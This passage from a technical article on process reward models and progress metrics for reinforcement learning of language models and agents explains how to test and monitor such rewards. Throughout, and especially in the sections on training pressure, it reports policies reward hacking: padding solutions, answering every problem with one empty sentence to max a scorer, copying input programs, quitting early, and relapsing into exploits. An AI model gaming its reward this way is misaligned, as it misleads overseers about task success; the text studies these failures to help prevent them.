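A reward that favours A encourages the policy to abandon C, but policies can lose variety even without such a reward. In the maze experiments of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, the policy first learned from up to 16 different paths per maze. During reinforcement learning with GRPO, its entropy, a measure of how widely its choices vary, fell within the first few hundred training steps. The same happened with RLOO, a similar method that compares each attempt with the average of the others. With their own method, TailRL, the policy kept much more of its entropy under the same reward.

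TailRL gives more weight to reward levels that few attempts reach. Suppose that of eight attempts at a maze, two hit a wall, five stop four-fifths of the way to the goal, and one follows a shortest path:

| Attempts | Reward | Reward minus group average | TailRL credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that hit a wall | 0 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Five that stop short | 0.4 | +0.025 | −0.058 |
| One on a shortest path | 1 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

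TailRL computes credit by splitting each increment of reward equally among the attempts that reach it, then subtracting the average. The six attempts that score above zero share the first 0.4, and the successful one also gets the remaining 0.6. Comparing each attempt with the plain average makes stopping short slightly more likely, while TailRL makes it less likely. When the initial policy found a shortest path only about once in ten thousand attempts, GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably, but TailRL succeeded.

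Since all methods used the same reward, the experiment shows that the training rule affects how much variety remains. Ramasubramanian and colleagues did not compare this reward with one that lacked the progress term, so the term's effect remains unknown. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of valid alternatives, because it also falls when a policy stops making mistakes.

Their experiment on program optimisation shows that a model can lose variety even without a progress reward. A language model rewrote slow programs to make them faster. A correct program earned a reward equal to its speed-up, and an incorrect one earned 0. Before training, only 2.1% of the model's programs were both correct and faster. Under GRPO and RLOO, it learned to copy the original program, which reliably earned a reward of about 1. After this training, the best of 1,024 attempts was on average no faster than the original,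 whereas under TailRL it was 7.7 times as fast.

Step rewards can also broaden the range of problems a policy can solve. Setlur and colleagues and *Save the Good Prefix* both reported that policies trained with step rewards solved more problems at least once in many attempts.

These measurements count solved problems, though, not the number of ways to solve each one. On the original map, a policy that always goes through A solves the task every time and so gets a perfect score. If the move from A to G later stops working, that policy always fails, while one that sometimes goes through C still succeeds on those attempts and can learn from them.

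## How can a progress metric be checked before training?

Scoring a few hand-made trajectories would have exposed most of the faults described so far before any policy trained on the metric. Other checks need attempts by the untrained policy, expert labels or a complete description of the task. All of these checks should use the credit that the trainer will assign, because the same step scores can be safe under one credit rule and harmful under another.

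### Loops, padding and alternative solutions

To test whether the agent can collect a reward repeatedly, the designer writes a trajectory that leaves a state, comes back to it and then finishes the task, and compares its return with that of finishing directly. On the five-place map, looping from A through B and back before going to G lowers the return by 0.19 under the outcome reward alone. With the bonus of 0.5 for entering A, the loop raises the return by 0.26. With potential-based shaping, it still lowers the return by exactly 0.19.

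A metric can pass this test and still favor some routes over equally good ones. Suppose the designer keeps the bonus and adds a penalty of 0.5 for moving from A to B. The loop now yields −0.24, but the route through A still earns 0.5 more than the equally good route through C. No loop on the map passes through C, so checking loops cannot reveal the problem.

In written reasoning, the text so far never returns to an earlier state, so the designer edits a good solution instead, as Gao and colleagues did with lines such as "Step done." The edits should remove steps as well as add them. For example, the three steps of a correct solution might score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.90, and an added repetition might score 0.95.

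| Version of the solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.60 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| With the repetition | 3.55 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Only the opening step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The repetition raises the sum and the mean, while cutting the solution short raises the mean and the minimum. The minimum would have passed a test that only added steps, yet some policies trained with it learned to reply with a single harmless sentence. Splitting one step in two and merging all steps into one would expose other faults. These edits test only for exploits the designer thinks of, and a policy may find others during training.

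The designer can look for neglected routes by collecting correct solutions from people or models that have not seen the metric. One solver might count the four-person committees with the standard formula, another by grouping them according to their highest-numbered member, and a third by building up from smaller clubs, all reaching 12,650. If one method scores far below the others, the metric is measuring conformity to a method. A small sample can easily miss a rare route. If 10% of successful attempts take a route that the designer did not foresee, there is a 35% chance that none of ten independent solutions will include it, and the designer needs 29 to bring that chance below 5%. Repeated samples from one model are less informative because the model tends to use the same methods each time.

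### Average scores for each kind of action

Next, the designer runs the untrained policy and averages the metric's scores for each kind of action. If the trainer compares all steps with each other, every kind of action the task requires should score at least as high as the average step. On WebShop, the required action of buying scored below that average.

Rare actions need a larger sample. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 20 purchases has a standard error of about 0.07, so a shortfall of 0.12, the size of the one on WebShop, would be less than two standard errors. The averages also hide mistakes within a kind of action, so a metric that gave right and wrong purchases the same score could pass this check.

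Rewarding an agent for the average quality of its steps can also encourage it to give up early. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for the steps of five models that used tools such as web search. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps. On hard tasks, it tended to stop before it could make more mistakes. The designer should therefore also check whether attempts with higher averages succeed more often.

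### Finishing the task from intermediate states

A progress metric ranks states by how close they are to success. For example, a metric for the task of putting a hot cup in a cabinet might give most weight to the cup's location. The designer can test the ranking by running a policy many times from each state and checking whether it succeeds more often from the higher-ranked ones.

| State | Metric | Successes in 20 completions |
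|---|---|---|
| At the microwave, no cup found yet | 0.2 | 4 |
| Holding the cold cup | 0.4 | 6 |
| Holding the hot cup | 0.6 | 14 |
| Cold cup in the cabinet | 0.8 | 2 |

The metric and the success rates agree on three of the six pairs of states. All three disagreements involve the state where the cold cup is in the cabinet. The task looks nearly finished in that state, but the agent still has to notice the mistake, take the cup out and heat it.

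Only the large reversals are reliable with so few completions. The success rate from the hot cup is 0.60 higher than from the cabinet, with a standard error of 0.12. The difference of 0.10 between the two lowest-scoring states has a standard error of 0.14. If the true success rates were 0.30 and 0.20, separating them by two standard errors would take about 150 completions from each state.

Testing 50 states with 20 completions each takes 1,000 runs, and the environment must be able to restart from a saved state. The result also depends on the policy that completes the runs. As with a prover, if the policy is too weak or too strong, its success rates can be too similar across states to distinguish them. A metric meant to judge correctness may disagree with success rates without being faulty.

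### Finding the wrong steps

The usual test for a correctness score is *ProcessBench*, the error-finding test from the earlier comparison of step labels. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built it from 3,400 solutions to math problems by twelve open models. Each label required agreement from three experts, out of at most five. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation, mostly for lack of agreement, so the hardest cases are probably underrepresented.

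If a scorer identifies the first error in a fraction a of the faulty solutions and clears a fraction b of the sound ones, its score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A scorer that marks every solution as correct has a = 0, so its F1 is 0. A scorer with a = 0.6 and b = 0.9 has an F1 of 0.72. The table shows F1 as a percentage for some of the trained PRMs and for language models that were only prompted to find the error.

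| Scorer | Grade-school problems | Hardest competition problems | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, Math-Shepherd (7B) | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| PRM, Skywork (7B) | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K (7B) | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Prompted Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Prompted QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
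| Prompted o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the PRMs then available generally did worse than prompted models. This holds for prompted models that are large or that reason at length before answering. But at 7 billion parameters, the prompted Qwen2.5 model did worse than two of the three PRMs in the table, even with a majority vote over eight answers. The Skywork PRM's fall from 70.8 to 21.0 shows the risk of testing a scorer on easier problems than the policy will face. The team had also chosen the threshold for a "correct" step on the grade-school set.

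A high F1 is weak evidence that a PRM will resist padding, because a repeated correct step still counts as correct. Zheng and colleagues also used a language model to make the steps similar in size before annotation, which made the labels more consistent but removed the very short and very long steps that policies have used to exploit PRMs.

Later benchmarks fill some of these gaps. According to *GPRM* (2026), PRMBench (2025) requires a scorer to find every error in a solution and tests for simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. PRMBench draws on PRM800K, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excluded every model trained on that dataset from the comparison. *LSR-Ben* (2026) covers logic and science and records the type of each error and why the step is wrong.

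Scores on these benchmarks also depend on how a model's numerical output is converted into a verdict. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used a fixed threshold of 0.5 on ProcessBench. According to *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), the protocol for VisualProcessBench, a benchmark with images, instead chooses the threshold that maximises each model's F1 and ignores steps labelled neutral. This protocol makes the test easier and excludes the harmless but useless steps that matter most for detecting padding.

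The labels used in training still make a large difference. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports an average F1 on ProcessBench of 27.7 for a PRM trained on success rates estimated from completions, and 36.6 for one trained on progress, following Setlur and colleagues. The older PRM trained on human labels scored much higher, at 56.5, although the experiments used different training setups.

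*AgentProcessBench* applies the test to agents. It has 1,000 attempts with 8,509 steps, from question answering, web research, function calling and customer service. Human experts labelled each step +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After a mistake, every step that depended on it also received −1 until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to an unrelated subtask. Two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could see suggestions from three language models, but new annotators who relabelled 100 of the attempts without suggestions still agreed with the original labels 84.1% of the time.

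Of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning did best, labelling 81.6% of steps correctly and placing the first error correctly in 65.8% of attempts. Among the Qwen3 and Llama models, which have 3 to 70 billion parameters, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did best, with 68.5% and 52.0% on the same measures. Based on the published label shares, marking every step as correct would give a step accuracy of roughly 60% on average and about 77% on the function-calling tasks, where most of the 20 models scored lower. The tests predate models released since the spring of 2026, which may do better.

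The errors matter more here than the averages. Both models that Fan, Chen and colleagues examined in detail gave +1 too often and were least accurate on neutral steps, many of which they labelled useful. Training with such a judge would reward harmless steps that achieve nothing, as in the padding experiments. Another recent benchmark, Agent Error Bench, tests whether a judge can find the earliest critical error in episodes from ALFWorld, WebShop and GAIA (a set of research tasks), which would not reveal whether the judge overrates neutral steps.

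According to the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, a reward model's accuracy on such benchmarks may not reflect how useful it is for choosing solutions, guiding a search or training a policy. The benchmarks give good reason to reject scorers that do poorly, but they don't show that the others are safe to train on.

### Comparing whole reward functions

Training a policy and watching its behaviour takes a lot of compute and can mislead in both directions, though it seems to be the most direct test. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward looks bad if the training algorithm fails, while a bad reward can still produce the right behaviour in one environment. If the task's true reward is known, a designer can compare the progress metric with it directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because potential-based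 shaping or multiplying by a positive constant changes the numbers without changing the ranking of policies.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that ignore such harmless differences. One version replaces the reward for each move with that move's advantage under some fixed policy:

standardised reward = reward + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here V is the policy's expected return under the reward being standardised, and the formula averages over possible next states when a move's result is random. Potential-based shaping cancels out of this expression. The method then lists each reward's standardised values and divides them by the square root of the sum of their squares, which removes differences in scale. The distance between the two rewards is half the Euclidean distance between the resulting lists.

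On the five-place map, the fixed policy chooses A and C equally often from S and goes straight to G from A. The table shows the standardised rewards for the outcome reward alone and with three additions.

| Move | Outcome only | With shaping | With 0.5 per entry to A | With 0.2 per entry to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| S to C | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| A to B | −0.19 | −0.19 | +0.26 | −0.01 |
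| All other moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance from outcome only | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that a distance near 0 means two rewards rank policies in nearly the same order, and a distance near 1 means they rank them in nearly the opposite order. The paper puts unrelated rewards at about 0.5, but with the distance used here, two perpendicular lists are 0.71 apart.

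The bonus of 0.2 gets a poor result, even though its best policy also solves the task, because the distance takes account of all policies, including those a learner may pass through on the way. With this bonus, looping forever returns 0.2 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.05, while going through C returns 0.9. A learner that switched from C to endless looping would raise its reward while its return on the actual task fell from 0.9 to 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that their distances give both an upper and a lower bound on the worst loss of this kind. Real training often stops short of the best policy, so a poor result is a useful warning even when that policy solves the task.

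STARC requires knowledge of how the environment responds to each move. The older EPIC distance, by Gleave and colleagues, does not. It removes shaping by adding averages over randomly drawn states and actions:

standardised reward = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital letters stand for the random draws. If a designer raises the potential of s by 1, the reward for every move out of s falls by 1. The average that the formula subtracts for those moves also falls by 1, so the change cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

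EPIC draws states independently, so it also needs rewards for moves that can't happen, such as going from C to B on the map. A handwritten rule can supply them, but a learned scorer wasn't trained on such moves, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that the scorer's values for them are inaccurate.

EPIC also comes with a guarantee. The task return lost by following the best policy for the metric, and not the best one for the task, is at most

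16K · (size of the task's reward function) · distance / (1 − γ)

K is at least 1 and measures how well the sampled moves cover the moves the two policies make. For a reward function of size 1 and γ = 0.9, a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 1.6, which is more than any policy can earn from the task reward on the map. The bound covers only optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC does not bound the worst loss over all policies, and in their experiments STARC distances followed that loss more closely than EPIC did.

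Both distances assume that the trainer credits each step with the full return that follows it. On the map, potential-based shaping has a distance of 0, but a trainer that credits each step only with its own score would still favour A. For language models, where every text is a different state, designers must also estimate the quantities from a small sample of moves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses this shortage of samples.

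### Rankings by people and by the clock

If there is no true reward, people can rank complete trajectories, and the designer can check whether the metric's returns rank them the same way. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced in 2025, measures this agreement. A simple score of this kind counts the pairs on which the metric and the person agree, subtracts those on which they disagree, and divides by the number of pairs the person ranked. It ranges from −1 to 1.

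Suppose a person ranks the two direct routes on the map equally, one loop below them and endless looping last, which gives five ranked pairs. With a bonus of 0.5 for entering A, the metric reverses all five and scores −1, while potential-based shaping scores 1. Lowering the bonus to 0.2 raises the score only to 0.2, because the metric still ranks both kinds of looping above the route through C. Without that route on the list, the same bonus would score a perfect 1. The check covers only the trajectories on the list, so the list should include failures, detours and unusual solutions.

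Robot developers can avoid human ranking by using recordings of successful demonstrations. Progress should generally rise over time, so developers check whether an estimator's values follow the order of the video frames. This measure is often called value-order correlation.

An estimator that ignored the images and returned the share of the video that had elapsed would get a perfect score of 1, because its values would rise with every frame. An accurate estimator could score lower. Suppose a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, so that its true progress over seven frames is 0, 25, 50, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. Of the 21 pairs of frames, the later frame has a higher value in 18, the same value in two and a lower value in one, so the true values score (18 − 1) / 21 = 0.81.

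Showing the frames in random order prevents an estimator from counting them, but it could still recognise what successful demonstrations usually look like at each stage. Failed attempts provide a stronger test. A metric based only on elapsed time reaches 100% at the end of every video, whereas a useful estimator should end lower when the attempt fails. Attempts in which the robot loses progress and never recovers it are especially informative, because elapsed time keeps rising after progress has fallen.

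### Exact distances in DetourBench

Failed attempts are most useful for testing a progress metric when the designer knows how close each one came to success. *DetourBench* (November 2026) makes this possible by restricting each task to a fixed network of records and actions, in which opening a record may reveal others or provide a credential. Each access counts as one step, and an agent can open any record it has discovered without retracing its path.

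A state consists of the records opened, the credentials obtained and whether the task is still open. A program starts from the initial state and lists every state reachable with one access, then every new state reachable with two, and so on. Because it searches in order of the number of accesses, the first success it finds uses the fewest possible. Running the same search from the state where an unfinished attempt ended gives the minimum number of accesses still needed. For the largest of the 25 tasks, the search covered 13,541 states and took 0.27 seconds, though the number of states can grow very quickly with more records.

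For a task with minimum L, an attempt that used C accesses and needs R more gets these scores:

efficiency (successful attempts only) = L / C

progress (unfinished attempts) = 1 − R / L

Five models attempted each task three times, which gave 375 episodes. Their success rates ranged from 58.7% to 96.0%, and their average efficiency in successful episodes ranged from 0.80 to 0.89. GLM-5.2 succeeded least often, but when it succeeded, it took shorter routes than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus. That order also held on the thirteen tasks that all five models solved at least once.

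All five models solved eight of the tasks every time, so a pass-or-fail score could not distinguish them on those tasks. One of the eight required at least 15 accesses. Claude Opus 5 averaged 17.0 and GLM-5.2 averaged 21.7. Neither model made repeated or invalid accesses, so a rule that penalised only those would have rated them equally. GLM-5.2 had opened valid records that the task did not require. The researchers chose most tasks partly because they revealed differences between the models, so the results show that such differences exist but not how common they are.

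A pass-or-fail score also gives all 99 failures the same value. In 95 of them, the agent used up its budget, which was one and a half times the minimum, and 47 of these ended within two accesses of success. In two others, the agent stopped early when it could still have succeeded, and in the remaining two it made a wrong decision that it could not undo.

These failures would immediately reveal the flaw in measuring progress as the share of the budget used. That metric would give 100% to all 95 attempts that ran out of budget, although their average progress was 77%. An agent that solved a task by the shortest route would score only about 67%. A designer could test any other progress metric against the exact distances in the same way.

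The exact distance has its own bias, because the search that computes it starts with the whole network and the agent doesn't. In a separate experiment with four models, removing one sentence that pointed to the right source of information lowered success by 41 percentage points. Among pairs of episodes that succeeded both with and without the sentence, removing it lowered average efficiency from 0.76 to 0.64, although the minimum number of accesses was the same. Some of the extra accesses were probably reasonable exploration, which a reward based on the exact distance would penalise.

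| Check | What it requires | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop back to an earlier state | One hand-made trajectory | Repeatable rewards | Bias between routes without loops |
| Add, remove, split and merge steps | A few good solutions | Rewards for padding or very short answers | Exploits nobody thought of |
| Score different valid solutions | Independent solvers | Bias against a method | Rare methods |
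| Average by kind of action | Hundreds of untrained steps | Necessary actions that score too low | Errors within one kind |
| Rank trajectories by hand | Human judgements | Bad attempts that outscore good ones | Trajectories not on the list |
| Compare with time order | Recordings, including failures | Estimates unrelated to progress | Clocks, if all recordings succeed |
| Complete from intermediate states | Many runs and saved states | States ranked in the wrong order | States that were not sampled |
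| Find the wrong steps | Expert step labels | Errors scored as correct | Often padding and step size |
| EPIC or STARC | The true reward, and for STARC the environment's rules | Differences in how rewards rank policies | Faults due to own-score credit |
| Exact distance to success | A complete map of the task | Detours and wrong estimates of progress | Whether exploration was reasonable |

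## What happens to the metric once training pushes on it?

Tests of a scorer before training only cover solutions that already exist. Training then moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including any wrong solutions that the scorer overrates. The same scorer can therefore be accurate on a test set and badly wrong on the solutions the policy produces a few hundred updates later.

Suppose half of an untrained policy's solutions are right and score 0.9, and another 49% are wrong and score 0.2. The score is misleading only for the last 1%, which are wrong but score 1.0, perhaps because they contain a phrase that the scorer associates with good work. If the trainer rewards the score and penalises drift from the starting policy with weight β, as in the menu and search box example, the best policy gives each kind of solution a share proportional to its original share times exp(score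 / β).

| Penalty weight β | Right | Wrong, low score | Wrong, overrated | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 0.025 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 0.95 |
| 0.0125 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 1.00 |

The average score rises with every row, while accuracy first nearly doubles and then falls to 2%. With a strong penalty, training mostly removes the obvious mistakes. Once those are gone, only the score difference between correct and overrated solutions matters, and the overrated ones score 0.1 higher.

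Making the error rarer helps surprisingly little in this calculation. If only one solution in a million were overrated, overrated solutions would still become as common as the right ones at a β of about 0.008, compared with 0.026 here. In a real run, though, the policy might never sample such a rare solution, in which case training could not reinforce it.

### High scores without right answers

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tests two families of PRMs for mathematics, first on fixed solutions and then as rewards. The Skywork PRMs estimate the chance of success after each step, so the paper uses the last step's score for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is designed to detect the first error, so the paper uses the lowest step score.

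For the fixed solutions, GPT-4o edited material from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four edits keep the meaning, and the other four damage the reasoning or its match with the question. The table shows the average change in score for the 7-billion-parameter scorers.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
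| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both scorers passed the first half of the test because changes of wording hardly affected their scores. The second half is harder to interpret because the paper's main text and appendix disagree about swapped questions. According to the main text, Skywork reliably penalises them, with scores typically falling by about 0.8, while Qwen mostly misses them. But the appendix table, reproduced here, shows a larger average drop for Qwen. An average of −0.20 is also hard to reconcile with a typical fall of 0.8, so the experiment does not settle which scorer detects swapped questions better.

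Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing more than they verify reasoning. The fixed-solution tests support a weaker claim, since Qwen's score fell by about 0.8 on average after two of the damaging edits. Some of the small drops may also be reasonable. In the printed example of a false assumption, the edit adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, and nothing shows that the calculation depends on it.

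The training runs are stronger evidence of a problem. The researchers used GRPO to train the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 AIME problems, with the PRM's score as the only reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so nothing lowers the minimum score.

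To find out what had raised the Skywork score, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy averaged 0.246 on these problems and the trained one 0.641. After rephrasing, the trained policy's solutions averaged 0.472. The share of the gain that depended on wording was therefore

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

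Accuracy on the training problems never rose above 4%, so much of the remaining 57% may come from the scorer overrating elaborate but faulty mathematics, rather than from better reasoning. The 43% attributed to learned style is also uncertain, because the comparison lacks a rephrased version of the untrained policy's solutions. If rephrasing lowered their scores too, by 0.02, the share would be 38%.

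Rephrasing lowered scores by only 0.02 in the test on fixed solutions, but by 0.17 for the trained policy's solutions. This would be expected if the policy had learned wording to which the scorer is unusually sensitive. The comparison is imperfect because the fixed-solution test used the larger Skywork model. An automated search also found text that raised the smaller Skywork model's scores for flawed solutions, but it mostly failed on the two larger scorers.

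These runs were a severe test because the policy was small, the problems were far too hard for it, and no outcome reward counteracted the scorer's mistakes. A policy that solves almost nothing has little accuracy to lose and few correct solutions to reinforce. But accuracy can also collapse on easier problems. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the scores of three different PRMs, again without checking answers, and accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0 and 2.2% within 30 to 40 steps. With one PRM, accuracy first rose from 53.1% to 55.2% at step 20, so an early improvement did not show that the reward was safe.

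### What to watch while training runs

Adding an outcome reward doesn't always prevent the problem. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to edit film trailers. A language model scored every turn, and the trainer compared each score with those of other attempts at the same turn. The trainer then added the result, with a weight of 0.5, to the GRPO advantage from the finished work. The weight stayed constant in one run and fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50 in another.

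| Training | Turns | Tool calls | Attempts cut off by a limit | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| With step scores, fixed weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| With step scores, fading weight | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

With the fixed weight, the step scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome scores fell. The agent looked at more images, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often than the agent trained on outcomes alone. It often ran out of budget before delivering anything, though any of these changes could pass for improvement. The step scores were informative early on, since fading them out gave the best result. Most of the gain over outcomes alone came from the longest type of task, where fading scored 0.293 and outcomes alone scored 0.201. The two methods were about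 equal on the other three types.

Zhao and colleagues saw the fixed-weight run before choosing when to fade the weight, so the schedule may not suit another task. A trainer needs signals that show when the score has stopped being useful. Four such signals follow from the failures described so far.

| Signal | Read some attempts when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Step score and verified success on held-out tasks | the score rises and success stays level | the score rises and success falls by more than chance would explain |
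| Number of steps | it changes quickly in either direction | attempts run into the limit or shrink to one step, and success does not improve |
| Mix of actions | searching or checking crowds out other actions | an action that every success requires keeps getting rarer |
| Score after rephrasing | rephrasing costs more than it did before training | the original score rises and the rephrased score does not |

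There have to be enough held-out tasks to distinguish a real fall in the success rate from chance. With 200 tasks and a success rate of 40%, the standard error is 3.5 points for each measurement and 4.9 points for the difference between two independent measurements. A fall of 5 points could easily be chance, but a fall of 10 should stop the run. The success measure also has to be independent of the step scorer. Zhao and colleagues used different language models for the two, but on their longest tasks a model still judged the outcome, so a gap between the two measures there shows only that the models' outputs differ.

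When success is too rare to measure reliably, a second scorer can help detect inflated scores. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared a policy trained directly on the Qwen PRM's scores with one trained by the paper's own method. The first policy averaged 0.51 from the Qwen PRM but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's PRM, which was not used in training. The second averaged 0.20 from Qwen and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd. Their verified success rates were almost identical, at 1.7% and 1.6%, so only Math-Shepherd's scores revealed that the first policy's Qwen score was inflated. They could not show that the second policy solved more problems.

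Longer solutions alone are not a reason to stop training. In the trailer experiment, the best agent took more turns than the one trained on outcomes alone. The attempts cut off at the limit distinguished harmful growth from useful growth. Drift from the reference model is another signal that is easy to record. Gadetsky and colleagues found that the policy trained with their unsupervised PRM took longer to exploit it and stayed closer to the reference model than the policy trained with human-labelled scores.

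A shift in the mix of actions can reveal a problem before success rates do. On WebShop, purchases fell by about 2.4 standard errors within three rounds, and detecting the drop didn't require judging whether any purchase was correct. Rephrasing detects a different kind of exploit. It would probably miss the empty introductory sentence, which is just as harmless when rephrased, but counting steps would reveal it immediately.

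After stopping training, returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit is safer than repairing the reward and continuing. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) took a policy that had already learned to exploit a flawed reward and trained it on the true reward for 80 steps. Exploitation almost disappeared. When the flawed reward was restored, persistent exploitation returned after 22 steps, compared with 164 when training from scratch. In another branch, the researchers blocked two of three known kinds of exploit, and the policy concentrated on the third. Fixing only the exploit found by monitoring may therefore shift the policy to another.

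### Step rewards only for right answers

Clip, Delta and PURE change how a trainer combines step scores. Another approach restricts when the scores count at all. *Save the Good Prefix* uses its PRM only on failed attempts, to find the first error. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, do the reverse and reward reasoning only when the result is correct. Their scorer gives the reasoning behind a program a single score between 0 and 1, with no separate scores for steps, and the program then has to pass a set of tests:

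reward = format + outcome + outcome × reasoning score

The format and outcome scores are each 0 or 1. If the format is right, a program that fails any test gets a total of exactly 1, however good its reasoning appears, and one that passes every test gets between 2 and 3.

The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, averaged 50.4% on the coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training on outcomes alone and 57.4% after training with the reasoning score added. Most of the gain from adding the score came from the easy and medium problems of LiveCodeBench and the hard set of BigCodeBench, while several other results barely changed. In a later version of the paper, renamed *ReCode*, the same kind of reward raised a mathematics model's average from 48.0% to 51.5%. Much of that increase came from AIME, where the model solved two more problems out of thirty.

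The later version also tests training without the condition. When the trainer simply added the reasoning score to every reward, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps and coding performance stagnated. Multiplying the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, which could still reward reasoning when a program only partly worked, also did worse than rewarding it only when every test passed.

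Training can still favour a policy that fails more often, even when the reasoning score counts only on successful attempts. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time with an average reasoning score of 0.5, and another succeeds 75% of the time with a score of 0.9. Leaving out the format reward, each success earns 1 plus the reasoning score, so the first policy averages 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 and the second averages 0.75 × 1.9 = 1.425.

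A smaller weight on the reasoning score limits this loss. If that weight is w, every success earns between 1 and 1 + w, and every failure earns 0. The policy with the highest reward must then succeed at least 1/(1 + w) times as often as the most successful policy. With w = 1, as in the formula, its success rate could in principle be as low as half the best possible rate. With w = 0.1, it would be at least about 91% of the best possible rate.

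GRPO's reward standardisation can undo some of that protection within a group. If all eight programs pass, and four have reasoning scores of 0.80 and four 0.82, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.01 with w = 1. The advantages are then +1 and −1, as large as if half of the programs had failed. Fan, Zhang and colleagues count the new signal from such groups as a benefit, but it comes entirely from the learned scorer and could reward padding in correct answers. In their experiment, however, the policy trained with reasoning scores used 23.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench than the one trained on outcomes alone.

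When every program in a group fails, all the reasoning rewards are zero, so the group provides no signal about reasoning. The method avoids rewarding failures that look good, but it also learns nothing from them, and most of a policy's attempts at its hardest tasks fail.

### Step scores when every attempt fails

One way to recover that signal is to rank failures by progress while keeping every failure below every success. *RLPF* (2026) does this for code. A failed program earns up to 0.10, depending on how far it gets, and a correct one earns at least 0.15, and more if it runs faster.

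This ordering compares individual programs, but a policy is judged on its average reward. Suppose a crash earns 0. A cautious policy whose programs always run but never give the right result averages 0.10. A more ambitious policy writes correct programs half of the time, each earning the minimum of 0.15, and programs that crash the other half. It averages 0.075, so the reward favours the cautious policy. Raising the minimum for a correct program above 0.20 would reverse this.

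Agrawal and colleagues, in the method they published in May 2026, keep the two kinds of reward in separate groups. For each step, let c be the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end of the attempt. The step's advantage is

the ordinary GRPO advantage of its attempt, if the group contains right and wrong answers

(c − mean c of the group) / standard deviation of c in the group, if every answer is wrong

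If every answer is right, the reward produces no update. The trainer uses the PRM only when the answer check finds no right answers, so the PRM's scores can't override the check.

The table shows average accuracy (%) on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, calculated from the published results. Dr. GRPO is a variant that corrects a bias in GRPO. The product rows multiply a solution's step scores into a single reward.

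| Reward in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right answers, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Right answers, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| Product of PRM scores, all groups | 10.0 |
| Product of PRM scores, only where every answer is wrong | 26.7 |
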